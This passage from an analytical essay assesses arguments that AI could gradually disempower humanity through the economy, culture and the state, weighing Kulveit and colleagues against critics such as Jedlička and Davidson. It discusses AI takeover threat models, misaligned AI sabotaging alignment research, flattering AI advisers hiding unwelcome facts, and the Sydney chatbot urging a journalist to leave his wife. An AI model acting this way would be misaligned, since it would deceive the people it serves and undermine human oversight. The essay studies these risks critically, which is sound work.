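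The first pressure is competition. As AI gets better at choosing investments, suppliers and stock levels, a company that insists on close human oversight would probably fall behind one that lets the software decide. How far behind depends on the business. A high-speed share trading firm could not compete if a person had to approve every order, whereas a family arranging a funeral may well pay extra to deal with a person. Like Critch and Russell, Kulveit and colleagues do not say how large the advantage must be before rivals have to follow.

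AI labour is also cheap to copy. A human translator takes years to train and can't be copied, but a company can run a thousand copies of a translation system for the price of the computing. This limits wages. If software does an hour's worth of translation for 2 dollars, a translator who used to charge 30 dollars can compete on price only by charging less than 2. The limit holds only where the software fully replaces the worker and computing stays cheap. If demand for chips and electricity raised the cost of that work to 40 dollars, the translator could compete again at 30.

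The third reason is a gap in regulation. Employers must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, and workers pay income tax, while AI carries few comparable costs. Suppose a worker takes home 30,000 a year but costs the employer 45,000, with the difference going to the state. Replacing the worker with software that costs 40,000 saves the firm 5,000, even though the software costs more than the worker receives, and the state loses 15,000 in revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call the current situation a "regulatory vacuum". That was slightly overstated even in January 2025, since the European Union's AI Act had entered into force the previous August, but the Act imposes nothing like a payroll tax on AI. A legislature could close this gap by taxing the software, so the third reason holds only while legislatures choose not to.

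Finally, the expectation of automation can discourage people from learning a skill and firms from teaching it. Fewer trained people then make automation more necessary, which confirms the expectation. Kulveit and colleagues call this self-reinforcing cycle "anticipatory disinvestment". But a shortage of skilled workers also counteracts the cycle, because it raises their pay and attracts new trainees. Radiology is a partial test. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. American hospitals went on training them, and in 2025 they still had too few. The case shows that a famous prediction is not enough to empty a profession, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen once software could do the whole job.

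In relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people's share of economic influence falls towards zero while they remain well off, living on investments, government payments or a basic income. The usual statistics look excellent, but more and more of the activity they measure is like building huge computing facilities to perform calculations no human understands, for goals that don't matter to humans. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing. This is a value judgement, and someone who cares more about comfort than control could reasonably reject it.

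In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is still rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains on which human survival depends. Both sentences depend on "might", but for the first of them simple arithmetic can supply a condition. Let total output be 100, of which people receive 90, and let bare subsistence cost them 20. Output then grows to 2,000 while people's share drops to 9%. They now receive 180, twice as much as before, so they are disempowered only in the relative sense. They fall below subsistence if food, land and energy become more than nine times as expensive. The move from relative to absolute disempowerment is therefore a race between people's income and the price of the few things they cannot do without. Kulveit and colleagues describe both runners but do not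 say which would win. (The average also hides people with no investments and no government payment, who would go hungry long before the total fell to 20.)

A more serious problem for the economic argument is who receives the money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, calls the argument "unconvincing as stated". Wages may disappear, but humans would still own shares, land and patents. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and very capable AI could invest it for them, provided that it does not sabotage them. Even if AI systems were paid, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them. The response concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so its objection shows that the end of wages would transfer economic power to a few humans, not that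 humanity as a whole would lose it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest two possible answers: some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and AI work may become too fast, large and complex for owners to oversee. The second seems more likely to matter because it requires no change in property law. An investor who cannot tell what a fund is doing has less control over it than their shares formally give them. But the investor can usually sell the shares, so the argument still needs a reason why owners in general could no longer take back what they had delegated.

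### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Stories, customs and beliefs vary, and the versions people pass on become common. Until recently, every idea needed human minds to carry it, which loosely limited how much it could harm people. For example, the Shakers, a Protestant sect that required celibacy, shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today.

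A formula from the study of epidemics shows how this limit works. Let *b* be the number of new people to whom each carrier of an idea passes it in a year, and *T* the number of years a person remains a carrier. The idea spreads if

*b* × *T* > 1

With *b* at 0.2 and *T* at 10 years, the product is 2 and the idea spreads. A version that ruins its carriers' lives, so that they die or give it up after 4 years, has a product of 0.8 and fades. AI systems can now write, recommend, summarise and read, so an idea can pass from one system to another without a person in between. An AI carrier has its own *b* and *T*, and neither needs to fall when people come to harm, so selection could stop favouring ideas that do people little harm.

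The limit was never tight, though. Relying on human carriers mainly prevents an idea from destroying them quickly. Smoking spread around the world even though it kills many smokers, because they die decades after passing on the habit. People have rejected most harmful customs by noticing the damage and arguing about it, rather than through this limit, and they can keep doing so as long as they have the time and means to argue.

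In the second mechanism, culture changes too fast for societies to correct harmful customs. AI can produce and test new variants of a message much faster than people can. Suppose a society takes five years to notice that a new custom is doing harm. It can still correct the mistake if customs change every twenty years, but if they change every year, several other customs, perhaps worse, will have replaced the first before anyone understands it. Kulveit and colleagues give no such rates. AI might also help people detect harm sooner, so the mechanism requires cultural change to speed up more than correction does.

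The third mechanism already has an example. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the conversation, and people discussed it online for weeks. Companies train language models on text from the internet, so the story became part of later models' training data. Models from other companies could then imitate the Sydney persona, and in 2024 Roose reported that several chatbots were hostile towards him, including one that ended a rant by saying it hated him.

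One AI system's output had affected the behaviour of others without any company planning it. But people were essential at every stage. Roose published the transcript because he expected it to disturb readers, and readers shared it because it did. Sydney therefore shows that AI output can re-enter training data, but not that ideas can thrive without appealing to humans. Developers can also filter training data and correct a model's behaviour afterwards, a form of balancing feedback. A better example for Kulveit and colleagues would be a phrase or habit that spread from model to model while people ignored it.

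*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, connects individual conversations to this larger process. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases in which using AI leaves a person with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically their own. Merely deferring to the AI does not count. At the level of society, more and more economically and culturally important work may fail to reflect human values if teams of people and AI produce work that expresses systematically different values from the work of people alone, and if those teams outcompete people working alone. This step is more testable than any of the cultural mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because researchers could compare what people produce with and without AI, and then how each group fares in the market.

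Relative disempowerment in culture could be pleasant. People would have films, music and companions made to their taste, but less and less influence over which ideas became common. In the absolute form, culture would harm them, for instance by exploiting psychological weaknesses that AI had learned to find. The distinction is less clear than in the economy, because culture has no equivalent of a subsistence income. Nobody has said how much manipulation a person can undergo before they can no longer look after their own interests.

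### The state

Citizens influence a government explicitly by voting, protesting and going to court. They also have influence because the government cannot work without them. Kulveit and colleagues identify several kinds of dependence that AI could remove.

Taxes are the plainest example of a government's need for its people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it draws most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies, that reason weakens, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it would have "little incentive" to ensure that citizens are represented. They specify what changes and in which direction, but leave open whether such a government would take away rights its citizens already have, which is harder than never granting them.

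Governments also need people to enforce their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within days. Armed drones and automated surveillance would leave a ruler dependent on far fewer people. Making AI obedient could make the danger worse, because a perfectly obedient weapon would carry out any order from whoever controlled it. Whether people lose this power to refuse depends partly on design choices that are not yet settled. Manufacturers could build military systems that refuse unlawful orders or require the consent of several officials. It also depends on whether the machines still need human mechanics and suppliers, who could stop work.

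The third kind of dependence concerns law. Human officials apply statutes and human judges interpret them, so laws cannot become much more complicated than a trained person can follow. A state run by AI would have no such limit. Citizens cannot effectively oppose a rule they don't understand, and a court decision that took thousands of pages to explain would be hard to appeal. However, people already pay accountants and lawyers to deal with laws they cannot follow themselves, and they keep a good deal of political influence. It would probably matter if no human expert understood the law either, since an accountant can tell a journalist that a tax rule is unfair, but Kulveit and colleagues do not identify the level of complexity at which public scrutiny would fail.

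In the relative version, the state might serve its citizens better than ever, with offices that answer at once and hospitals that run on time. Elections would still take place, but their results would change very little. In the absolute version, the state would stop protecting people or providing for them, and they would have no way to make it resume. Jedlička describes this endpoint as a techno-bureaucracy that works effectively but has lost its democratic mechanisms.

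Rivalry between states could push them in this direction. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed the problem in an interview recorded in August 2025. In the summary given by the interviewer, Wiblin, people who cannot contribute to the economy have only activism left, and will use it to demand a larger share of what AI produces. A democracy with millions of unemployed, full-time activists may then be at a disadvantage against a government that restricts civil liberties. But repression gives a state an advantage only if protest would weaken it more than the policing does, and if silencing people does it no other harm. Governments that punish criticism often fail to hear about their own mistakes, and better surveillance might reduce this weakness but would not necessarily remove it.

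### How trouble in one system spreads to the others

If people lost influence in only one system, they could use the others to win it back. In nineteenth-century Britain, for example, campaigners turned public opinion against child labour in the mills, and Parliament restricted it. Culture influenced the state, which then changed the economy. Kulveit and colleagues consider how the economy, culture and state moderate one another, so Jedlička's objection that the slow accounts contain only feedback that makes things worse is not quite fair to them. But they argue that AI would undermine this moderation, and they give three reasons.

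Influence can pass from one system to another, such as from the economy to politics, whatever purpose it serves. Clean-water campaigns and cigarette companies can both pay lobbyists. Wealth buys political access, and political power produces wealth, whether or not ordinary people benefit. These channels have often worked in people's favour because people held much of the money and most of the votes. If AI-run companies held the money, the same channels would carry their influence instead.

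Second, the same incentives act on the economy, culture and the state. AI that is cheaper and faster than people appeals to a factory owner, a film studio and a tax office. These shared incentives can make it more likely that all three systems fail people together. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a thousand cases. If a single cause lay behind every failure, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Kulveit and colleagues are right that correlated failures are worse, but a common cause also makes a common remedy possible. For instance, a tax on computing would slow the replacement of people in all three systems.

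The third reason is what they call burden shifting, in which a remedy for one system places more weight on another. Their main example is redistribution, which many people regard as the obvious answer to mass unemployment. It works like this:

1. Companies replace their workers with AI, and wages disappear while profits grow.
2. The government taxes the profits and pays every citizen an income.
3. Citizens can buy what they need again, so the economic problem seems to be solved.
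4. They now depend on the government for that income, while the government, which draws its revenue from AI companies, no longer depends on their work.
5. The government can threaten to cut the payments or attach conditions to them, and citizens have no wages to fall back on.

Benefits that replace lost wages restore people's spending power but give the state more leverage over them. If a person earns 38,000 in wages and receives 2,000 in benefits, a government that stops the benefits takes away 5% of their income. If the whole 40,000 comes from benefits, the government takes away all of their income. This leverage is dangerous only if the state can use it, so people have to rely on elections and courts to prevent that, and AI may be weakening both at the same time.

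Alaska has made such payments since 1982, giving nearly every resident an annual dividend from a fund built up with oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto because the dividend, like other spending, needed yearly approval. His successor won office after promising full payments, but residents still did not get them. Even a popular payment seems to last only as long as a government chooses to fund it. But Alaskans turned the cut into an election issue, and nobody made the dividend conditional on political loyalty. They could resist partly because most of them had jobs and did not live on the dividend, an advantage that people in the example would lack.

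Governments could give people shares in AI companies instead of payments. Shareholders have a legal claim that does not need renewal in every budget, and taking their shares away would alarm other owners too. This would considerably reduce the government's leverage, but it would also shift the burden again, this time to the courts that enforce property rights and to whoever actually controls the companies. Kulveit and colleagues could raise the same objection to any protection, because every protection depends on some institution. The burden-shifting argument therefore applies widely, but it supports a definite conclusion only when the institution that takes on the burden is already too weak to bear it.

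### Applying the five questions

Every link makes clear what changes and what the change affects. The table focuses on conditions that remain open and on observations that would count against a link. Kulveit and colleagues do not propose these observations.

| Link | Condition left open | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace people with AI | How much cheaper or better the AI must be | Pay and employment rising for years in jobs that AI can fully perform |
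| People lose their spending power | Who owns the AI, and how fast necessities become dearer | Income from shares and public payments making up for lost wages in most households |
| Ideas spread without regard to human welfare | How much of their spread bypasses human attention | AI output that bores people also disappearing from later AI systems |
| Governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need | Whether existing rights survive the loss of leverage | Governments extending rights as their revenue shifts from wages to AI profits |
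| Rulers no longer need willing soldiers and police | Who commands and maintains the machines | Courts successfully stopping the unlawful use of automated forces |
| A remedy in one system weakens people in another | Whether the second system can bear the extra weight | Citizens who live on public payments voting out governments that threaten to cut them |

The table omits how strongly and how quickly each link operates because Kulveit and colleagues give no size or period for any of them. This is understandable for ideas about culture but a more serious omission for the economy. Economists routinely estimate how employment responds to the price of machines, and whether the change took ten years or a hundred would determine whether legislatures had time to act.

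The final step, from lost influence to catastrophe, requires that people also be unable to regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving people as the loss of meaningful influence together with the permanent lack of any realistic means of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge, as shareholders do when they leave a company to its managers. People might therefore still be able to take back control of a world in which AI makes nearly every decision. In their executive summary, Kulveit and colleagues reason that extinction is plausible because the disempowerment "would be global and permanent" and because human flourishing needs substantial resources. This argument assumes permanence, which is the point a sceptic would most want them to establish.

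It is also unclear who or what would deprive people of food and safety in the absolute version. Markets or an indifferent state could do it by neglect, or a hostile AI system could easily overpower people who had handed over the economy, the police and the army. In the comments on the forum post that introduced the preprint, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, someone who appears to be one of its authors admits that the connection with AI takeover "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper". The commenter adds that a large part of the reason for studying gradual disempowerment is the belief that it makes a takeover more likely. On that view, some of the danger lies on the decisive pathway and depends on AI systems that seek power.

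## The critics' view: societies push back, and slow loss of control needs other failures

Jedlička, a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to fight the changes described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, which would make a long, smooth decline unlikely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if nobody fought back, machines that obeyed their owners would leave somebody in control, so humanity as a whole would lose its influence only if the machines disobeyed.

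### How people might react

Jedlička released his paper as a preprint in August 2026. It lists no journal and has apparently not yet been peer-reviewed, unlike the two works he criticises. He values both but finds them technologically deterministic because, in their accounts, AI advances, society suffers the effects, and hardly anything people do changes AI's course. The complaint also applies to other research, since Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or people's capacity to act.

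Jedlička argues that the account neglects interpretation, because people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. When a company lays off staff, he argues, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI replaced them. Predictions can also change what they predict. Karl Marx forecast a conflict between workers and factory owners, and his theory gave workers' movements a cause and their opponents something to organise against. By the same reasoning, a widely read warning that people will lose control of society might lead them to prevent it.

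Beliefs have large effects only when people organise around them. Jedlička imagines two opposing blocs. The "AI-loyalists" are AI entrepreneurs and everyone whose job depends on their industry, and the "anti-AI radicals" are people who have lost their work or their independence to AI. Each bloc gives the other a reason to grow, a process he calls mobilisation and countermobilisation. He thinks displaced workers may organise better than in the past because many are now highly skilled professionals. His precedents are the English textile workers known as Luddites, who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

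Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence in 1812, soldiers put down the Luddites, and the textile industry went on mechanising. The farm labourers did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969), a history of the riots, that the threshing machines did not return on their old scale. But steam-powered threshing was spreading by the 1850s, so the labourers had delayed mechanisation by perhaps twenty years. A similar delay with AI could be valuable if people used it to build protections.

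Jedlička also describes two psychological mechanisms with opposite effects. One is attachment, the lasting bond that children form with those who care for them. He cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots in their homes, though the robots could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with AI companions might later defend the companies that make them. The other is reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat, as when a teenager wants to see a film more because a parent has forbidden it. An AI carer that watched and restricted people could provoke the same urge.

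Another of Jedlička's mechanisms is lock-in, which keeps a society on the course it has already taken. Britain built railways of two different track widths until an Act of 1846 set a standard for most new passenger lines. Jedlička notes that lock-in often owes less to technical merit than to politics, habit and money already spent. He thinks early decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models openly, may have similarly lasting effects. But lock-in is not a form of resistance, because it can also preserve a society's dependence on AI. A government that dismisses its tax inspectors and trains no new ones may find that dependence as hard to reverse as the width of its railways.

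Finally, political systems absorb new technology differently. The European Union has strict AI rules and a tradition of social protection, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy and public debate, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds, and he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. A single country where people kept their influence would show others that it was possible. But such a country might not last if competition between countries harms slow adopters.

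### The social singularity

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which machine intelligence advances so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in the life of a society, which people cause because they expect the technological singularity. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation does not qualify.

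Suppose millions of people become convinced that AI will make their skills worthless within five years. Students abandon their courses, unions strike, and a party wins an election by promising to close data centres, all before any system can do the work. This upheaval may prevent the technological singularity, in which case predicting it would have helped stop it from happening.

Jedlička (2025) had already argued, in the seminar abstract *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?*, that social factors make a social singularity more likely. He complained that models of technological progress underestimate the chance of slowdown, standstill or reversal. His 2026 paper allows for more outcomes. Upheaval might halt AI, AI might advance anyway because people ignore the warnings, or a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

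This range of outcomes makes the idea hard to test. Jedlička does not specify how strong a reaction must be, so nobody could recognise a social singularity until they knew whether it had changed AI's course. He admits that he offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios, and he leaves later research to specify when each mechanism decides the outcome. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out. Past societies often corrected their mistakes with technology, but he warns that this record may suffer from survivorship bias, because the people looking back are those whose societies survived. He names what changes and what it affects, but he does not say how strong the effects are and gives few conditions for them, which is largely true of the accounts he criticises as well.

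### Do the two accounts leave resistance out?

Jedlička objects that both accounts turn people into "relatively static onlookers". As stated, the objection is unfair. Citizens resist surveillance in Kasirzadeh's political loop and riot in her 2040 scenario, and her zigzag line allows for "potential local recoveries". Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, although they expect an AI-strengthened security apparatus to contain it. Both works also recommend policies, which would be pointless if technology determined every outcome.

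But neither work describes resistance that succeeds. In Kasirzadeh's article, resistance and riots only make matters worse, and she gives no cause for the recoveries in her graph. Nobody in either account wins a strike, an election or a court case that leaves people stronger for the next dispute. Jedlička's claim that such accounts under-specify balancing feedback is better supported.

### When pushback is enough

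Balancing feedback can slow a decline without stopping it. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 5 to AI every year. Let *L* be the total they have lost so far, and suppose that society wins back a tenth of that total each year:

yearly change in *L* = 5 − 0.1 × *L*

The loss levels off at 50 points, where people win back as much each year as they lose. If they won back a quarter of the accumulated loss each year instead of a tenth, it would level off at 20. A society like the one Jedlička describes, in which people stay as able to organise as ever, would behave roughly like this.

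But Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become less able to push back as institutions stop needing them. So suppose that the amount people win back also shrinks in proportion to the influence they still have:

yearly change in *L* = 5 − 0.1 × *L* × (100 − *L*) / 100

Now people never win back more than 2.5 points in a year, and the loss continues until they have no influence left. A society that pushed back harder, starting at a quarter instead of a tenth, would still limit the loss to about 28 points. All these figures are invented, but they show that the existence of balancing feedback cannot settle the dispute, because the outcome depends on how strong the pushback is at first and how quickly it weakens as people lose influence.

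Kulveit replies to critics who expect one institution to make up for the failure of another. When he argues that automation will reduce people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he argues that the state will need its citizens less, they appeal to democratic institutions and culture. When he raises the danger to culture, they turn back to the economy or the government. He calls this a shell game. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time. He sees this pattern most often among specialists, who know one system well and assume the others will keep working.

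The reply counters Jedlička's suggestion that Europe's social protection could absorb large job losses, because that suggestion assumes governments can still pay for it and still answer to voters. It does not affect his argument about mobilisation, since people often form movements when their institutions are failing them.

The shell-game argument can also be reversed. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the post's author asks why the economy, culture and the state, which start out healthy, would not keep each other healthy if they reinforce one another. To answer, Kulveit would have to show that AI damages all three faster than any of them can repair the others. The pattern he describes in his conversations, which he calls a personal impression, cannot show this. He also reports that many clever people "flinch" from the argument and change the subject to more familiar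 AI dangers, but even if they do, that is not evidence that the argument is right.

### Resistance so far

Jedlička cites a 2026 report of a collective attempt by opponents of AI to halt the development of the most advanced models by poisoning their training data. Saboteurs publish corrupted text where AI companies are likely to collect it, hoping that models trained on it will make mistakes. The attempt shows that some people are angry and skilled enough to organise, but not that they have slowed AI development. If such sabotage worked, it could make matters worse, since corrupted training data is one of the small faults that Kasirzadeh expects to spread from system to system.

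California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, also from 2026, shows that a legislature can still make companies keep a person in a process they might find cheaper to automate. But such a rule does not stop a company from replacing workers with software, and a manager can comply by approving whatever the software recommends. Researchers would need to know how often managers overrule the software to determine whether the ban preserves any human influence.

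The clearest success on Jedlička's list is the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers. After 148 days, the union won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. The writers won largely because the studios needed scripts, so their victory is evidence of what workers can achieve while employers depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues would not dispute that. A successful campaign by people whose work was no longer needed would better support Jedlička's view.

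### If AI obeys, who loses control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a set of rough notes, apparently written by Tom Davidson in August 2025. Commenters address the author as Tom, and the subject fits Davidson's research on how small groups could use AI to seize power. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems either serve the people who own or direct them, or they do not.
2. If they do not, and they seek power for themselves, the danger is an AI takeover, which researchers already study under that name.
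3. If they do, the people who own capital, run the leading AI companies and hold high office can use AI to protect their own position.
4. Everyone else may lose influence, but they lose it to other people.
5. So the slow loss of control by all of humanity is much less likely than either a takeover or an extreme concentration of power.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Davidson thinks a few countries and companies will dominate AI, with perhaps dozens of people in charge. If these people had truthful AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control. A group that small could probably agree on a way to prevent it, especially since its members would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish cheaters. He guesses that total disempowerment with alignment solved is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by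 misaligned AI. He gives no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as a measure of his confidence.

Davidson also thinks people could deal with a slow danger as it appeared, with help from AI, whereas after a coup it might be too late. This is a good reason to work on preventing coups first, but the argument assumes that people will still be able to act once they understand the problem, as in the first of the two equations above.

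He recognises a case between obedience and rebellion. AI systems might not seek power and yet serve people badly, for instance by flattering them or hiding unwelcome facts, and competition might spread such systems anyway. He considers this a distinct and interesting danger but doubts that it would last, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were fairly well aligned, each generation would help to improve the next, but badly aligned systems might sabotage the work, and the danger would again be a takeover. He concedes that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its tasks more complex, so that even millions of AI researchers could not catch up.

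Some of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". In a reply, a commenter who appears to be Kulveit distinguishes two meanings. In the first, an aligned system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts among those wants tolerably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system met this standard. In the second, an aligned system does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. He agrees that disempowerment would then require misalignment, but this meaning makes Davidson's claim true almost by definition. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the preprint, uses the first, narrower meaning. It treats disempowerment as the default result even if developers align AI with themselves and its users, because people would keep voluntarily handing over more power.

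The same reply questions whether the people officially in charge would stay in charge. British tax collectors still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what they collect or how the money is spent. AI systems in a ministry might likewise serve the ministry instead of the minister. Another commenter objects that people noticed kings losing their power. The English beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a takeover by force than a gradual loss of influence.

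In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compares humanity to the English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Their case shows that owners can fall behind even if nobody takes anything from them. But the new wealth went to other people, such as mill owners. Humanity would lose its position in the same way only if the wealth went to machines that kept it for their own purposes, and an obedient machine would hand it to its owner.

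### A case in which every AI obeys

Suppose a hundred people own all the world's automated companies, nobody else earns a wage, and every AI system does exactly what its owner orders. Fifty cautious owners approve each large decision themselves, and their companies grow by 5% a year. The other fifty tell their systems to act without asking, and their companies grow by 10% a year. If the two groups start equally rich, the cautious owners' share of the wealth falls from 50% to about 9% in fifty years.

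So far the case supports Davidson. Billions of people have lost their economic influence and fifty of the hundred owners have lost most of theirs, but the other fifty can still overrule their machines at any time. Power has become concentrated among a few people without anyone planning a coup. Davidson thinks the slow accounts are most convincing when they describe a small group gaining power this way, because its members let competition continue.

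The last fifty owners would lose control too only if they became unable to take back their orders. Competition might tempt them to give up that ability, because other companies may prefer to deal with a firm whose promises no human can cancel. An owner could therefore win business by ordering the AI to ignore all the owner's later orders. If all fifty did this, every machine would still be carrying out its owner's instructions, but no living person could change what the world economy does.

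Davidson would expect the owners to foresee this and agree to forbid such orders. One commenter suggests they might not, because a person might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI act without restriction afterwards. Each person who accepts makes it harder for the others to compete without doing the same. The commenter adds that even people who would all gain from cooperating may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

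The owners' advisers might also fail to warn them. In another argument against his own view, Davidson imagines that companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. The companies come to believe their own assurances that the AI is truthful, until nobody has an adviser who would give a warning. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that the danger is large. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thinks this truthfulness may well carry over to questions they cannot check.

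The case shows that everyone could lose control even if AI obeys. But for that to happen, orders that nobody can withdraw must be profitable enough to tempt the owners, and the owners must fail to forbid them. Fifty owners might fail to forbid such orders where three would succeed. So if power becomes concentrated, as Davidson expects, this ending becomes less likely, and the other ending, in which a few people keep control, becomes more likely.

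That ending could itself be a catastrophe. If the fifty owners ruled badly and nobody could ever remove them, most of humanity would have lost its prospects as surely as if machines had taken over. The remedies would differ, since competition law and wider ownership of AI companies do more against a few powerful people than against a misaligned AI. But the two dangers are connected. One commenter on Davidson's post points out that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable.

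## Does losing economic value mean losing political power?

People whom employers and governments need can refuse to work, pay taxes or fight. Kulveit and colleagues expect this leverage to fade as AI takes over the work. The path they describe from the workplace to the state has four links:

1. AI replaces workers.
2. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, falls.
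3. Households lose income or bargaining power.
4. Governments become less responsive to them.

Any of these can fail even if the one before it holds. A country could automate much of its work and keep a high labour share because the remaining workers had become more valuable. Workers whose share had collapsed might still vote a government out. The evidence is also uneven. Statisticians count jobs and pay every month, but nobody has yet observed a state that depends on AI profits for its revenue.

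As a baseline, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. However, consumer spending could stay near 70% after wages had fallen if people had enough other income, such as pensions, benefits and investment income, to replace them.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the danger to workers with a graph in which wages grow for a while and then crash. They based it on simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by Korinek and Suh (2024), who define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can.

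Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks that differ in complexity. They prefer to measure complexity by the computing power a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. A hospital, for example, cannot make up for missing surgeons by keeping better records.

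A small example with invented numbers shows what follows. Let *F* be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* the stock of machines and *L* the amount of labour. Suppose the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is one half. Korinek and Suh's equation for total output then reduces to

output = 1 / (*F*²/*K* + (1 − *F*)²/*L*)

The wage is the extra output that a little more labour would produce. With 9 units of machines and 1 unit of labour, the results are:

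| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 75% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Automation helps workers at first. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and their work is valuable because it is scarce. The wage peaks at about 4.3, when machines can do 68% of tasks, then falls as the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. At 90%, labour is no longer scarce and the wage has collapsed, even though a tenth of tasks still require a human. Beyond that point (where the equation stops applying), some people do tasks that machines could do equally well, so everyone earns what a machine earns.

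Investment can reverse this. If the stock of machines grows from 9 units to 99 while machines can still do only 90% of tasks, labour becomes the bottleneck again and the wage rises to about 30. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once machines can do everything, more investment no longer raises the wage, which is 1 however many machines there are.

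The final collapse in wages depends mainly on the assumption that human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh defend this assumption by arguing that the brain has finite computing power. But they also analyse the opposite case, in which some tasks always remain unautomated. If enough of these tasks remain, wages can rise forever; otherwise they still collapse eventually. Kulveit and colleagues' graph shows only a future in which the unautomated tasks run out within a fixed time.

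The model also contains no new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh accept that technology creates new jobs but treat each as a new combination of old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, combines defining a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If that is right, new jobs won't protect workers permanently, because machines will eventually be able to do the tasks involved. People may still want a human to do certain work, such as that of a priest or a judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

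The model also doesn't predict when any of this will happen. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five because Geoffrey Hinton gave that range in May 2023. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse and later recover. A legislator would need to know which path the economy was on, but the paths could look much the same during the first years of falling wages.

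### Has AI begun to replace workers?

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of replacement. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP, ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could affect, and compares employment in the more and less exposed occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

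Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. About half the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and the data show no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, let alone the 40% loss in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

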